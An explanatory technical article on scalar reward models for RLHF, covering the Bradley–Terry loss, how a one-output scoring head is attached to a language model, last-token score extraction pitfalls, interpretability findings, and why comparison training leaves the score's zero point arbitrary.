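# Scalar reward heads on language models: what the output score does and does not mean

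## What a reward model is and how it learns from comparisons

A reward model takes a prompt (what a user typed) and a response (what a language model wrote back) and returns one number, the response's score. Developers train it to predict which of two responses people would prefer. They then use its scores in place of human judgement, which is too slow and expensive to gather for every response a language model writes in training. To build most reward models, developers take a language model that has already learned from a large body of text and replace the layer that predicts the next word with a small layer that outputs a single number. Mathematicians call a single number a "scalar", so these models are commonly called scalar reward models.

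Developers mainly use these models for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for training chat assistants. A language model, called the policy, writes responses to many prompts. The reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. In *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, Lambert compares the reward model to the environment in ordinary reinforcement learning. A video game awards points by fixed rules, but no such rules exist for "give a helpful answer", so developers have to learn the reward from people's choices.

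### Why developers collect comparisons

A reward model learns from labelled preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a record of which response somebody preferred. The preferred response is called "chosen" and the other "rejected". Developers could instead ask people to grade each response, say from 1 to 5, and train a model to predict the grade, but people may use the scale differently, with one giving a 4 where another would give a 3.

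In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), raters watched pairs of one-to-two-second video clips of simulated robots or Atari games and picked the better clip. Each comparison took three to five seconds on average. Raters could also call the clips equally good, which counted as half a vote for each, or incomparable, which removed the pair from the data. The team chose comparisons because people found them much easier to give consistently than absolute scores. With 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, the team taught a simulated robot to do backflips, a behaviour that had no ready-made reward formula.

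"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also tested whether comparisons are a worse training signal than numerical rewards. The researchers replaced the human with a program that knew the true reward, then trained one version of the reward model on comparisons and another on the true totals. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, and the researchers thought this was probably because the rewards varied so much in size that predicting them directly was hard. On the Atari games, neither version was consistently better. The case for comparisons is therefore partly that people find them easier and partly that models learn better from them on some tasks.

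The practice carried over to text. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, another chapter of the same book, reports that developers commonly train on relative rankings and keep any grades as supplementary information. On many labelling screens, people also rate how strong their preference is, for instance on a five-point scale from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", but developers usually keep only the direction. Some pairs need no human labeller. In mathematics, a program can pair a correct answer with an incorrect one, and many teams use a language model to label pairs.

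Lambert points out that the chosen response in a comparison is better only relative to the alternative shown next to it. Both may be wrong or both excellent, and the preference label doesn't record which.

### The Bradley–Terry model and the training loss

To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. Nearly all scalar reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model. Write r_A and r_B for the scores of responses A and B to the same prompt. Then

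P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The difference r_A − r_B is called the margin. The logistic function, an S-shaped curve, turns the margin into the probability that A is preferred to B. A margin of zero gives 50%, and as the margin grows, the probability approaches 100% without reaching it. Swapping A and B turns a probability of 80% into 20%.

The formula looks less arbitrary in its older form, where each item has a positive strength p and A beats B with probability p_A / (p_A + p_B). An item three times as strong as its rival therefore wins three times out of four. Writing each strength as p = exp(r) and dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(r_A) gives the formula above, and a threefold difference in strength becomes a score difference of about 1.1. Ernst Zermelo developed this model in the 1920s to rate chess players from incomplete tournaments, around the time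 that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone developed a closely related one to measure attitudes. In 1952, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the version named after them. Elo ratings in chess use the same curve in different units, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one.

Training then needs a measure of how badly the model predicted each recorded choice. This is the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the person actually made:

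loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected)

If the model gives both responses the same score, the loss is 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2). The loss falls to 0.05 if the chosen response scores three points higher than the other, and rises to 3.05 if it scores three points lower. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average loss over all pairs, which amounts to making the recorded choices as probable as possible under the model.

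For each pair, the loss pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down with equal strength, which is one minus the probability the model gave to the person's choice. The push is therefore 0.05 if the model gave that choice a 95% probability, and 0.9 if it gave it 10%. Disagreement between people keeps the margin between scores finite. If 73 of 100 people prefer A to B, the loss for that pair is lowest when A scores about one point higher than B. A larger margin would increase the loss on the 27 dissenting choices by more than it reduced it on the other 73.

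For InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. Lambert explains that such pairs are highly correlated and that a model overfits when they are scattered through the training data, so developers put all pairs from one prompt into the same batch and average their loss. They also usually train on the data only once.

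The assumption is questionable. Under the formula, raters almost never choose the lower-scored response when the margin is large enough, but tired or careless raters sometimes pick the wrong response however large the margin. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the rater answered at random, which caps the predicted probability at 95%. Lambert's account of standard practice uses the plain formula, without this cap.

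### A running example

Take two prompts with two responses each, and suppose that one reward model has scored all four.

| Prompt | Response | Score | Margin | Implied preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 2.0 | 1.0 | A over B: 73.1% |
| 1 | B | 1.0 | | |
| 2 | C | −3.0 | 2.0 | C over D: 88.1% |
| 2 | D | −5.0 | | |

For prompt 1, the margin is 2.0 − 1.0 = 1.0, and 1 / (1 + exp(−1)) is 0.731. The calculation is the same for the negative scores in prompt 2, where the margin is −3.0 − (−5.0) = 2.0 and 1 / (1 + exp(−2)) is 0.881. So the model predicts that about 73 in 100 people would pick A over B, and about 88 in 100 would pick C over D.

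The scores of A and C can't establish which response is better, because A and C answer different prompts. The formula converts A's five-point lead into a 99.3% probability that A would be preferred, but in the usual preference data both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so no rater ever chose between a response to prompt 1 and a response to prompt 2. In the 2017 experiments with robots and games, by contrast, raters compared clips that generally started from different situations. It is also unclear whether C scored −3.0 because it is a bad response or because this model gives low scores on that prompt.

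### Four questions about one number

The puzzle about A and C mixes together several questions that a single score invites:

- Which of two responses to a prompt ranks higher?
- By how much?
- Where does zero lie, and does a negative score mean a bad response?
- Does the level carry over, so that 2.0 on one prompt means the same as 2.0 on another prompt, or from another reward model?

We can answer only some of these questions from a number, and the psychologist S. S. Stevens gave the standard account of why. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had spent seven years considering whether anyone can measure a sensation such as loudness, without agreeing. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, replied that there are several kinds of measurement, which differ in how far one can change the numbers while they remain useful for their purpose.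 Three of his kinds matter here, and temperature illustrates all of them.

An ordinal scale records only order, so stretching or squeezing it doesn't change what it records as long as the order stays the same. The thermoscope, the ancestor of the thermometer, had an ordinal scale. It showed that one thing was hotter than another, but not by how much. According to *Thermoscopes, thermometers, and the foundations of measurement* (2011), the two instruments could not be distinguished until the work of the chemist Joseph Black, around 1760.

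An interval scale also fixes the relative size of differences. The step from 10 to 20 °C equals the step from 20 to 30 °C, and the two steps are still equal in Fahrenheit, where the readings are 50, 68 and 86. The zero is a convention, so 20 °C is not "twice as hot" as 10 °C. In Fahrenheit, the same two readings have a ratio of 1.36. Multiplying every reading by a positive constant and adding another constant preserves the relative size of differences.

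A ratio scale also has a true zero, so the only harmless change is to multiply every value by the same positive number. In 1946, Stevens wrote that absolute temperature was "probably" a ratio scale. His later table, which *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces, lists Kelvin as a ratio scale without qualification. On the Kelvin scale, 20 °C is about 3.5% hotter than 10 °C.

Ranking two responses requires only an ordinal scale. Measuring how much better one is requires an interval scale, and treating zero as the border between good and bad requires training to have fixed the zero point. The median response stays the same under any change to the scores that preserves their order, but a policy's mean reward over a thousand prompts is meaningful only if the scores have equal intervals. Stevens did not want to ban averages of ordinal numbers, since they often led to fruitful results in practice,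 but he urged caution about the conclusions.

Whether the level carries over between prompts is a separate question, because Stevens assumed that one scale applies to all the objects being measured. If someone reset a thermometer's zero each time they carried it into another room, it would still measure differences within each room, but readings of 5 in the kitchen and −3 in the cellar would not show which room is warmer. A reward model could behave the same way, with a different zero for each prompt.

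### Where scalar reward models are still in use

Scalar reward models no longer supply all of the reward in language-model training. For tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and multiple-choice questions, developers typically reward a correct final answer directly. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey of how developers train AI agents, attributes this to the method's low cost and high reliability, and cites the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 as the leading example.

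Where no such check exists, a second language model can write a judgement. Developers either prompt an ordinary model to act as judge or train a "generative reward model", which writes a critique before its verdict. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4 uses a generative reward model for tasks that are hard to verify, and that companies often document such practices only in part. *AgentOmnia* (2026), a report on training agents, combines rule checks with written criteria and converts both to a 0 or 1.

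Speed is a large part of why scalar reward models are still used. Generating written judgements takes time, and *AgentOmnia* identifies computing generative rewards as a main bottleneck in training. A scalar reward model reads the text once and generates no text. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, Roitman (2026) classes it as a fast decision model. He says such models can answer in 10 to 70 milliseconds, while a text-generating model typically takes between half a second and five seconds. These figures cover the whole class and vary with model size and hardware.

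The sources disagree about how accurate generative reward models are. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes them as more accurate and more transparent, while Lambert finds that they tend to score lower than existing reward models on tests built for reward models. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026), which proposes a generative model, acknowledges that scalar models are efficient and often strong on material like their training data. Its main objection is that they give no reasons. A judge's accuracy also depends on how the question is asked. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), three language models judged research hypotheses that scientists had rated, and performed at chance or worse. They improved when the researchers asked directly which of two hypotheses was better, which removed the option of a tie. The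 researchers used the Bradley–Terry formula for their own reward model.

Several developers mix the methods. *GLM-4.5* (2025), the technical report on a large language model, describes using fixed rules, a trained reward model and a critique-writing model together. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on its successor, lists rules, "outcome reward models" and generative reward models, and notes that the generative ones are harder for the policy to exploit but give noisier scores. Lambert warns that "outcome reward model" has several meanings, so we can't tell from the label alone whether GLM-5's were trained on pairs.

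*BaseReward* (2025), on a reward model for images and text, describes one such mixture. A response that exactly matches the known answer gets a reward of 1. Any other response gets its score passed through the logistic function, a number between 0 and 1. This mixture beat the exact-match rule alone on all nine reported figures, by 0.6 to 7.6 points. But the Bradley–Terry model applies the logistic function to the difference between two responses' scores, whereas this method applies it to a single score. A wrong answer with a score of zero therefore gets half the reward of a correct one, which makes sense only if a score of zero has a meaning on its own.

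## How a scoring layer is attached to a language model

Whether a score of zero means anything depends partly on the scoring layer, which turns the language model's internal state into a score. In a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta with about eight billion weights, the scoring layer has 4,096 weights and sometimes one added constant. The rest of the reward model is the language model itself, which developers usually retrain along with the scoring layer.

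### From text to one number

A reward model processes text almost exactly as a language model does. Software joins the prompt and response into one text and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then represents each token as a list of numbers, called its hidden state. The length of this list is the model's width, which is 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B.

The hidden states pass through 32 layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each token separately. Both add their output to the hidden state. After the last layer, a normalisation step rescales each hidden state to a standard magnitude. The state at any token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's state, h, can reflect the whole response.

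Up to this point the two kinds of model are the same. A language model now multiplies h by a table of weights with one row for every token in its vocabulary. Llama 3.1 8B has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so the table holds 128,256 × 4,096 weights, about 525 million. It yields 128,256 numbers, which the model converts into probabilities for the next token. A reward model has a single row, w, in place of the whole table. It multiplies each entry of h by the matching entry of w, adds up the products, and adds a constant b, called the bias:

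r = w·h + b

No conversion to probabilities follows, so r can be any number, positive or negative.

Developers rarely write this layer from scratch. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the most common route as a "sequence classification" class in Hugging Face's Transformers library, which appends a small linear layer to a language model. A simplified version in Python looks like this:

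```python
class RewardModel(nn.Module):
    def __init__(self, backbone):
        super().__init__()
        self.backbone = backbone      # language model without its vocabulary layer
        self.score = nn.Linear(backbone.config.hidden_size, 1)   # w and b

    def forward(self, input_ids, attention_mask):
        out = self.backbone(input_ids, attention_mask=attention_mask)
        per_token = self.score(out.last_hidden_state).squeeze(-1)
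        positions = torch.arange(input_ids.shape[1], device=input_ids.device)
        last = (positions * attention_mask).argmax(dim=1)        # last real token
        return per_token.gather(1, last[:, None]).squeeze(1)     # one score per text
```

The backbone is the language model without its vocabulary layer, and the scoring head is the layer named `score`. The code processes several texts at once, and these must be the same length, so developers add meaningless padding tokens to the shorter ones. The attention mask has a 1 for each real token and a 0 for each padding token. The code computes a number at every token and keeps only the one at the last real token.

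To get the scores of A and B from the running example, suppose that hidden states had three entries, with w = (1, −1, 0.5) and b = 0. Let response A end in the state h_A = (2, 0.5, 1) and response B in h_B = (1, 0.5, 1). Then

r_A = 1×2 − 1×0.5 + 0.5×1 = 2.0
r_B = 1×1 − 1×0.5 + 0.5×1 = 1.0

and the margin is 1.0, as before. The computation of r_A makes no use of B. The two responses meet only in the training loss, which has a practical benefit. For InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, could score each ranked response once and reuse that score in all its pairs.

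### Seven years of the same design

The design goes back to Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They wanted a reward model that already understood language, so they started from a version of GPT-2 with 774 million weights and put a random linear function on top of its final hidden state. GPT-2 had a width of 1,280 and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so the head had 1,280 weights where the vocabulary layer had 64 million. Labellers picked the best of four continuations of a text, and the loss compared the chosen score with the other three. (With two options instead of four, this is the Bradley–Terry loss.)

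In some runs, Ziegler and colleagues kept collecting labels while the policy trained, and they retrained the reward model 19 times. Each time, they discarded the old head and put a new, randomly initialised one on the original language model. They also normalised the scores to keep the scale consistent across versions.

The following year, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They started with a language model that they had already trained to write such summaries and again added a randomly initialised linear head, which gave each complete summary one score. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues removed the vocabulary layer from a fine-tuned GPT-3 model and trained the rest to output a single number. They used only reward models with six billion weights, partly to save computation and partly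 because training with 175 billion could be unstable.

Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026) used almost the same recipe in *CRISP*. They trained reward models to judge whether advice suits the culture in which a situation takes place, such as advice on whether to open a farewell gift in front of German colleagues. They put a randomly initialised linear head on each of two small Qwen3 models, computed the score from the hidden state at the last non-padding token using the formula above, and trained with the Bradley–Terry loss.

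CRISP changed the training data. When each reward model picked the best of 16 responses, the picks of CRISP's 0.6-billion-weight model averaged 3.87 out of 5, compared with 3.83 for the best general-purpose reward model tested, which has 70 billion weights. The same automatic evaluator graded both the training responses and this test, which favours CRISP. But the small model also led on a second benchmark with its own grading method, so its advantage doesn't come only from learning to match that evaluator's grades.

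### Initialisation and training

The backbone is pretrained, but the head starts with random weights. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) openly reproduced the Reddit summarisation work and documented choices that papers tend to leave out. They draw the head's weights from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√(d + 1), where d is the width. For a width of 4,096, the standard deviation is about 0.016. If the entries of h are around 1 in size, the first scores are also around 1 in size. Stiennon and colleagues printed 1/(d + 1), which Huang and colleagues call a typo, but the two agree if the printed figure is a variance.

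The first scores carry no information about quality. Training has to supply that, and the algebra of a pair shows how:

r_A − r_B = (w·h_A + b) − (w·h_B + b) = w·(h_A − h_B)

The bias cancels in the difference between two scores, so training on comparisons doesn't change it. The early papers set it after training to choose the zero point of the scores. Training can widen the gap between the scores of good and bad responses by turning the weight vector w towards the direction in which those responses differ, or by changing the backbone so that they differ more along w.

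If developers froze the backbone and trained only w, they would be fitting a logistic regression that predicts people's choices from differences between hidden states. Such a model could use only distinctions that the pretrained network already encodes linearly. Yuan and colleagues train every weight in both the backbone and the head, and the earlier recipes also trained the two together.

The backbone accounts for most of a reward model's ability. Huang and colleagues put the same kind of head on three sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, and measured within-prompt accuracy, the share of pairs that a model orders as the labellers did. This accuracy rose from 62.8% with one billion weights to 66.9% with 2.8 billion and 68.9% with 6.9 billion.

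Huang and colleagues also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without adding a head. A response's score can then be calculated from how much more probable the trained model makes it than the starting model did. Given the same training pairs in the same order, DPO was less accurate than the reward model at all three model sizes. One cause they suspect is that a linear head can easily learn large changes in score, while DPO has to shift the probabilities of many tokens to achieve the same change.

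### One output or nineteen

A head can have more than one row of weights. Nadaf (2026) examined one such model, ArmoRM, in *reward-lens*, a software library for studying the internals of reward models. ArmoRM's head has 19 rows, one for each objective, which its developers fitted to ratings. Each row has 4,096 weights, the width of the model, so the head has 77,824 in total, far fewer than a vocabulary layer. A separate gating network uses the prompt to set how much each objective counts, and the final score is the weighted sum of the objective scores.

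Write g₁(x) to g₁₉(x) for the weights that the gating network gives for prompt x. The score is then

r = g₁(x)(w₁·h) + … + g₁₉(x)(w₁₉·h) = (g₁(x)w₁ + … + g₁₉(x)w₁₉)·h

leaving out any biases. ArmoRM therefore still multiplies h by a single list of 4,096 weights, but the list depends on the prompt. Two responses to the same prompt get the same list. Responses to different prompts may not, so ArmoRM could weigh one quality heavily for a coding question and lightly for a request for a poem.

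### Why only the last position counts

The code computes a number at every token, but the loss includes only the number at the final token. Training never compares the earlier numbers with anyone's judgement, and they change as a by-product of training the final one. It is therefore a mistake to read them as a running assessment of the response.

Huang and colleagues report the reward model's output at each token of one summary, which a policy had written about a relationship. Over the first six tokens, the outputs lie between −4.47 and −7.04. Over the last four, "leave me alone?", they rise with each token from −4.63 to 0.24. The output at the end-of-text token, which marks where a response stops, is 0.65, and this is the summary's score. The rise doesn't mean that the summary got better as it went on, and averaging the outputs over all tokens would give an acceptable summary a very low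 score. The researchers found that outputs before the end-of-text token were almost always negative with every policy and reward model they examined, and they call these outputs "non-valid".

The end-of-text token works as the place to read the score only because developers used it that way in training, and another marker would work as well. Huang and colleagues cite a remark by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that OpenAI's newer systems take the score at a dedicated reward token.

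A program can pick the wrong position in several ways, and the mistake is easy to miss because the program still returns an ordinary-looking number and raises no error.

Lambert's sample code finds the last real token by counting the real tokens and subtracting one. This works if the padding comes after the text, but software that generates text needs the padding in front. With three padding tokens followed by five real ones, in positions 0 to 7, the code gives position 4, which is the second real token, instead of position 7, which is the last. The code above avoids this error by finding the highest position with a 1 in the mask. When Huang and colleagues adjusted their code for both kinds of padding, the average difference in score for their largest model was about 0.0005.

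Huang and colleagues locate the end of a text by finding the first padding token and stepping back one. Many developers use the end-of-text token as padding instead of adding a separate token. The first match is then the real end-of-text token, and stepping back one selects the token before it. The summary about the relationship would then get 0.24 instead of its correct score of 0.65. Huang and colleagues advise against reusing the token for a different reason, which is that training then ignores the end-of-text token and the language model doesn't learn to stop.

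Software may truncate a text that exceeds the maximum length, leaving the last remaining token partway through the response. If the same summary had lost its final two tokens, the model would have returned −1.83, a drop of 2.48 points. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that margin corresponds to a 92% probability that the higher-scoring text is preferred. Because the error would affect only long responses, it could be mistaken for a penalty for length.

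During policy training, some responses reach the length limit without producing an end-of-text token. Huang and colleagues treat the score of such a response as undefined and replace it with a fixed −1. They intend this partly as a penalty, but it penalizes an unfinished response only relative to responses that score above −1. In one of their examples, a human-written reference summary scored −1.66, which is lower than an unfinished response would score.

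### Other heads with the same shape

A language model with a one-output linear layer on top may be a value model rather than a reward model. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm that all these OpenAI projects used, needs a value model as a second network. At each token, the value model estimates the total reward the policy will collect from there to the end of the response. Its head has the same form as a scoring head, and Stiennon et al., Ouyang et al. and Huang et al. all initialised it with the trained reward model's weights.

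At the start of training, the value model and the reward model give identical scores, including the invalid ones in mid-response. PPO then trains the value model at every token, so its mid-response scores become real forecasts. These forecasts are specific to one policy and include the penalty for departing from the reference policy, so they still don't measure the quality of a half-finished text. Stiennon and colleagues kept the value model separate from the policy because updates to a shared network could partly destroy the policy's pretrained abilities early in training.

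An "outcome reward model" estimates whether a solution, to a mathematics problem for example, will turn out correct. Lambert's code defines its head with the same line as his code for a Bradley–Terry reward model. Each solution in the training data has one label, 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, and developers copy that label onto every token, so the number at each token is valid as an estimate of eventual correctness. A "process reward model" scores each reasoning step. In Lambert's version, its head has three outputs (incorrect, neutral and correct), and training uses them only at the end of a step.

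A classifier is the most similar to a reward model, because it can also take its output at the last non-padding token. Yuan and colleagues trained one alongside their reward model to predict whether a response rests on the relevant cultural norm. Its linear head also uses that token, but has two outputs instead of one. The first output minus the second gives the log odds that the response belongs to the first class, so a difference of zero means a 50% probability. In a reward model, log odds come from the difference between the scores of two responses.

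The same Hugging Face class can hold a reward model or a sentiment classifier, and the weights of a one-output head don't show which it is. A developer who downloads one has to find out what loss it was trained with before interpreting its scores.

### The score as a direction

Geometrically, the formula r = w·h + b treats h as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions and w as an arrow in that space. The score is how far the point lies along the arrow, multiplied by the arrow's length, plus b. Moving the point at right angles to the arrow doesn't change the score. In the three-entry example, adding (1, 1, 0) to h_A gives (3, 1.5, 1), which also scores 2.0 because the changes to the first two entries have equal and opposite effects on the score. Two responses can therefore produce quite different values of h and receive the same score.

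Nadaf built *reward-lens* on this geometry. Researchers already have tools for tracing how a language model arrives at its next token, but these tools work through the vocabulary layer, which a reward model lacks. Nadaf replaced that layer with w. Because every block adds its output to the hidden state, the final state is a sum: the initial representation of the token, plus the output of 32 attention blocks, plus the output of 32 MLPs. Multiplying each term by w splits the score into 65 contributions and the bias. (The final normalisation complicates this, since its scaling factor depends on the whole state. Nadaf treats it as part of w.)

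One can also apply w to the hidden state after each layer to see how the margin between two responses develops. Nadaf did this for ArmoRM and for Skywork, a single-output reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B, using about 695 preference pairs from the RewardBench test set. For each pair, he recorded how far through the network the margin first reached half its final size. In Skywork, this happened on average at 90 to 93% of the depth in all four categories of pairs, or around the 29th of 32 layers. In ArmoRM, the category averages ranged from 64 to 78%, and the depth varied much more between pairs.

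These figures need similar caution to the mid-response numbers, because training fitted w only to the final layer's states. An earlier layer could already separate the better response from the worse one along another direction, which later layers then turn towards w. The measurement shows when the preference becomes visible along w, which may be later than when the network first computes it. For ArmoRM, Nadaf also approximated the scoring direction by averaging the model's 19 directions instead of using the gating network's mixture.

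Nadaf also extracted directions for six concepts, among them agreement, verbosity and confidence, by comparing hidden states for contrasting texts. Adding each direction to Skywork's hidden state raised the score in proportion to the amount added. For all six, the slope was between 2.8 and 3.0 times the cosine of the angle between the direction and w. Such a constant ratio follows from the formula when the addition reaches the head more or less unchanged, so these results mostly confirm the algebra. Oddly, confidence and hedging, which are near opposites, raised the score by similar amounts. The six directions may share a component that has little to do with the concepts they are named after.

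The main result of *reward-lens* is that a block's contribution along w did not predict its causal effect on the score. The last few MLPs contributed the most, and the final one was among the ten largest contributors for at least 192 of 200 pairs in every category that Nadaf reports. To measure causal effects, he took a block's output for the rejected response, inserted it while the model processed the preferred one, and recorded how much the score changed. Across the 64 blocks, the rank correlation between contribution and causal effect averaged −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM, and four of the six individual correlations were negative. On Skywork's helpfulness pair, replacing the late MLPs' outputs had almost no effect, while replacing the first MLP's output changed the score by 30 points.

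Nadaf attributes this to redundancy, arguing that other paths through the network can make up for a late block but nothing can make up for an early one. This can't be right for the final MLP, because only the normalisation and the head come after it. Swapping its output at the last token should change the score by roughly the difference between its contributions to the two responses. Perhaps it contributed about equally to both, or perhaps the swap failed to line up the last tokens of two texts of different length. The 30-point change is also suspicious, since the average margin on helpfulness pairs was only 6.4 points. A change that large suggests that the swap put the network into a state that no real text would produce.

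The correlations also come from a single preference pair per category and model, as Nadaf acknowledges. They are enough to show that a block's contribution to the score can be a poor predictor of the effect of intervening on that block, but not to show how often this happens or whether the early layers matter as much as the swaps imply.

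## Why the zero point is arbitrary

Training on comparisons fixes the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, but not the scores themselves. In the running example, A scored 2.0 and C scored −3.0. A reward model that gave A −2.0 and C −7.0 could fit the same preference data equally well, because the difference is still 5.0.

### Constants that cancel

Suppose we add one constant, k, to every score a reward model gives. The margin between A and B becomes

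(r_A + k) − (r_B + k) = r_A − r_B

and the constant has gone. The predicted probability and the loss depend only on the margin, so neither changes for any pair, and nor does the average loss.

The constant can also differ between prompts. Both responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt x, so we can add an amount c(x) that depends on the prompt but not on the response y:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)

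Within each pair, both scores move by the same c(x), and the margin again stays the same. This amount is the prompt offset. Because of it, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, call the Bradley–Terry model "underdetermined": infinitely many reward models fit any set of comparisons equally well. Here are the four scores from the running example with −4 added for prompt 1 and +6 for prompt 2:

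| Prompt | Response | Old score | Offset | New score | Margin, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 2.0 | −4 | −2.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | B | 1.0 | −4 | −3.0 | |
| 2 | C | −3.0 | +6 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | D | −5.0 | +6 | 1.0 | |

If a rater chose A in the first pair and C in the second, the losses are 0.31 and 0.13 with both the old and the new scores. But all four scores have changed sign, and C is now five points above A instead of five below.

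Prompt offsets are the only changes to the scores that preserve every margin. If r′_A − r′_B equals r_A − r_B, then r′_A − r_A equals r′_B − r_B, so both scores have moved by the same amount. The same argument applies to every other response to that prompt.

Comparing more responses to the same prompt doesn't fix the zero point. An InstructGPT ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairs, but only eight of the score differences are independent, and the other 28 follow by addition. Adding the same constant to all nine scores changes none of these differences. Ouyang and colleagues trained the reward model on about 33,000 prompts, so the comparisons left about 33,000 such constants undetermined, one for each prompt.

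Offering raters more than two options at once still leaves the zero point arbitrary. For their four-way choices, Ziegler and colleagues gave each continuation a probability of exp(r), where r is its score, divided by the sum of exp(r) over all four. Adding a constant c to all four scores multiplies every term by exp(c), which cancels and leaves the probabilities unchanged.

### The same argument inside the scoring head

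The bias b in the scoring head is the simplest example of a constant that training can't set. The loss pushes the chosen and rejected scores in opposite directions with equal strength, and b is part of both. If the rater chose A over B, that strength is 0.269 (one minus 0.731), so the gradient (the rate at which the loss changes as b changes) is

−0.269 + 0.269 = 0

The two pushes cancel for every other pair too, so b stays at its starting value unless something unrelated to the comparisons moves it, such as weight decay, a common technique that pulls weights towards zero. *BaseReward* uses a more elaborate head, with two layers and a nonlinear function between them, but a bias in the final layer would still add the same amount to both scores.

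Deleting the bias would not fix the zero, because the hidden states of two responses to one prompt can also have a part in common, and this part cancels too. In the three-entry example, h_A was (2, 0.5, 1) and h_B was (1, 0.5, 1), so their difference is (1, 0, 0). The second and third entries have no effect on the margin. Suppose that the second entry were 4.5 in both states. With w = (1, −1, 0.5), the scores would be

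r_A = 1×2 − 1×4.5 + 0.5×1 = −2.0
r_B = 1×1 − 1×4.5 + 0.5×1 = −3.0

These are the shifted scores in the table above, and b is still zero.

Training on this pair also doesn't change the weights on the entries that A and B share. Its gradient for w is −0.269 × (1, 0, 0), which affects only the first weight. But pairs from other prompts may differ in the second entry, and training on them might change the second weight from −1 to −2. The scores of A and B would then each fall by another 4.5 points, even though no rater had looked at either response again.

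The level of a prompt's scores thus comes from the network's starting weights and everything else it learned. The level is arbitrary in that the comparisons don't constrain it, but it isn't random, and in trained models it can carry some information about quality.

### Why a negative score is not a verdict

The training supports only the claim that C beats D with a probability of about 88%, so C's score of −3.0 doesn't mean that C is a bad response.

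In one comparison, a user asks for the capital of Australia. Both responses correctly name Canberra, one in a full sentence and one in a single word, and 73 of 100 people prefer the sentence. In the other, a user asks how to poison a neighbour's dog without getting caught. Both responses give workable instructions, and 73 of 100 people prefer the clearer set.

Raters could plausibly reward the clearer instructions. When a user asked for something potentially harmful, Ouyang and colleagues prioritised helpfulness during training. They asked labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations.

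For both prompts, the loss is lowest at a margin of about 1.0. Scores of 2.0 and 1.0 have this margin, and so do scores of −3.0 and −4.0. A reward model could therefore give positive scores to both sets of poisoning instructions and negative scores to both correct answers, and still have the lowest possible loss on these two prompts.

Adding a refusal to the responses to the second prompt would help. If nearly all raters preferred the refusal, it would have to score several points above both sets of instructions, and those margins would show that refusing was better. The refusal's own score could still be 8 or −8, so the sign would add nothing to the evidence from comparing the instructions with a response that people already consider acceptable.

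Developers can also collect judgements of single responses, and these can fix a zero point. Eisenstein and colleagues note that reward models trained on such judgements, for example whether a text is toxic, are not underdetermined. To evaluate their models, Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rate each response's overall quality from 1 to 7 and record whether it gave harmful advice, but the reward model's loss used none of these labels.

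### Choosing a zero after training

Adding the same number to every score doesn't change how well the scores fit the comparisons, so developers can put the zero wherever they like. Three OpenAI projects each chose a different place.

Ziegler and colleagues scored samples from the language model they were about to train, then rescaled the reward model so that these scores had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A score above zero is therefore higher than the language model's average before training, and one point is one standard deviation of its scores at that stage. The rescaling changes the margins as well as the zero point. If the sample scores had a mean of −1.5 and a standard deviation of 2, A's score would go from 2.0 to 1.75 and B's from 1.0 to 1.25. With the new margin of 0.5, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a 62% probability that A is preferred to B, instead of the 73% the reward model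 had learned.

Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the reference summaries in their dataset, which Reddit users had written of their own posts, averaged 0. A score above zero then meant that a summary scored higher than the average human-written one, which was a harder standard to meet. When raters compared the references with summaries from a large model trained only to imitate such summaries, they preferred the model's summary 43% of the time. If the reward model agreed with the raters, that model's summaries would probably average below zero. If Ziegler's team had started from the same model, their normalization would have made its samples average exactly zero.

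Being better than the average reference doesn't make a summary good. Labellers gave only 23% of the Reddit references the top mark for overall quality. On a dataset of news articles, they preferred the first three sentences of an article to the reference summary. If the zero point had been based on those news references, copying the first three sentences of each article would probably have earned a positive average score.

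For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues set the bias so that the responses labellers had written to show the model how to behave had an average score of 0. They did this because the loss is "invariant to shifts in reward". Their prompts included requests for stories, brainstorming, summaries and factual answers, so a score above zero is higher than an average over very different tasks.

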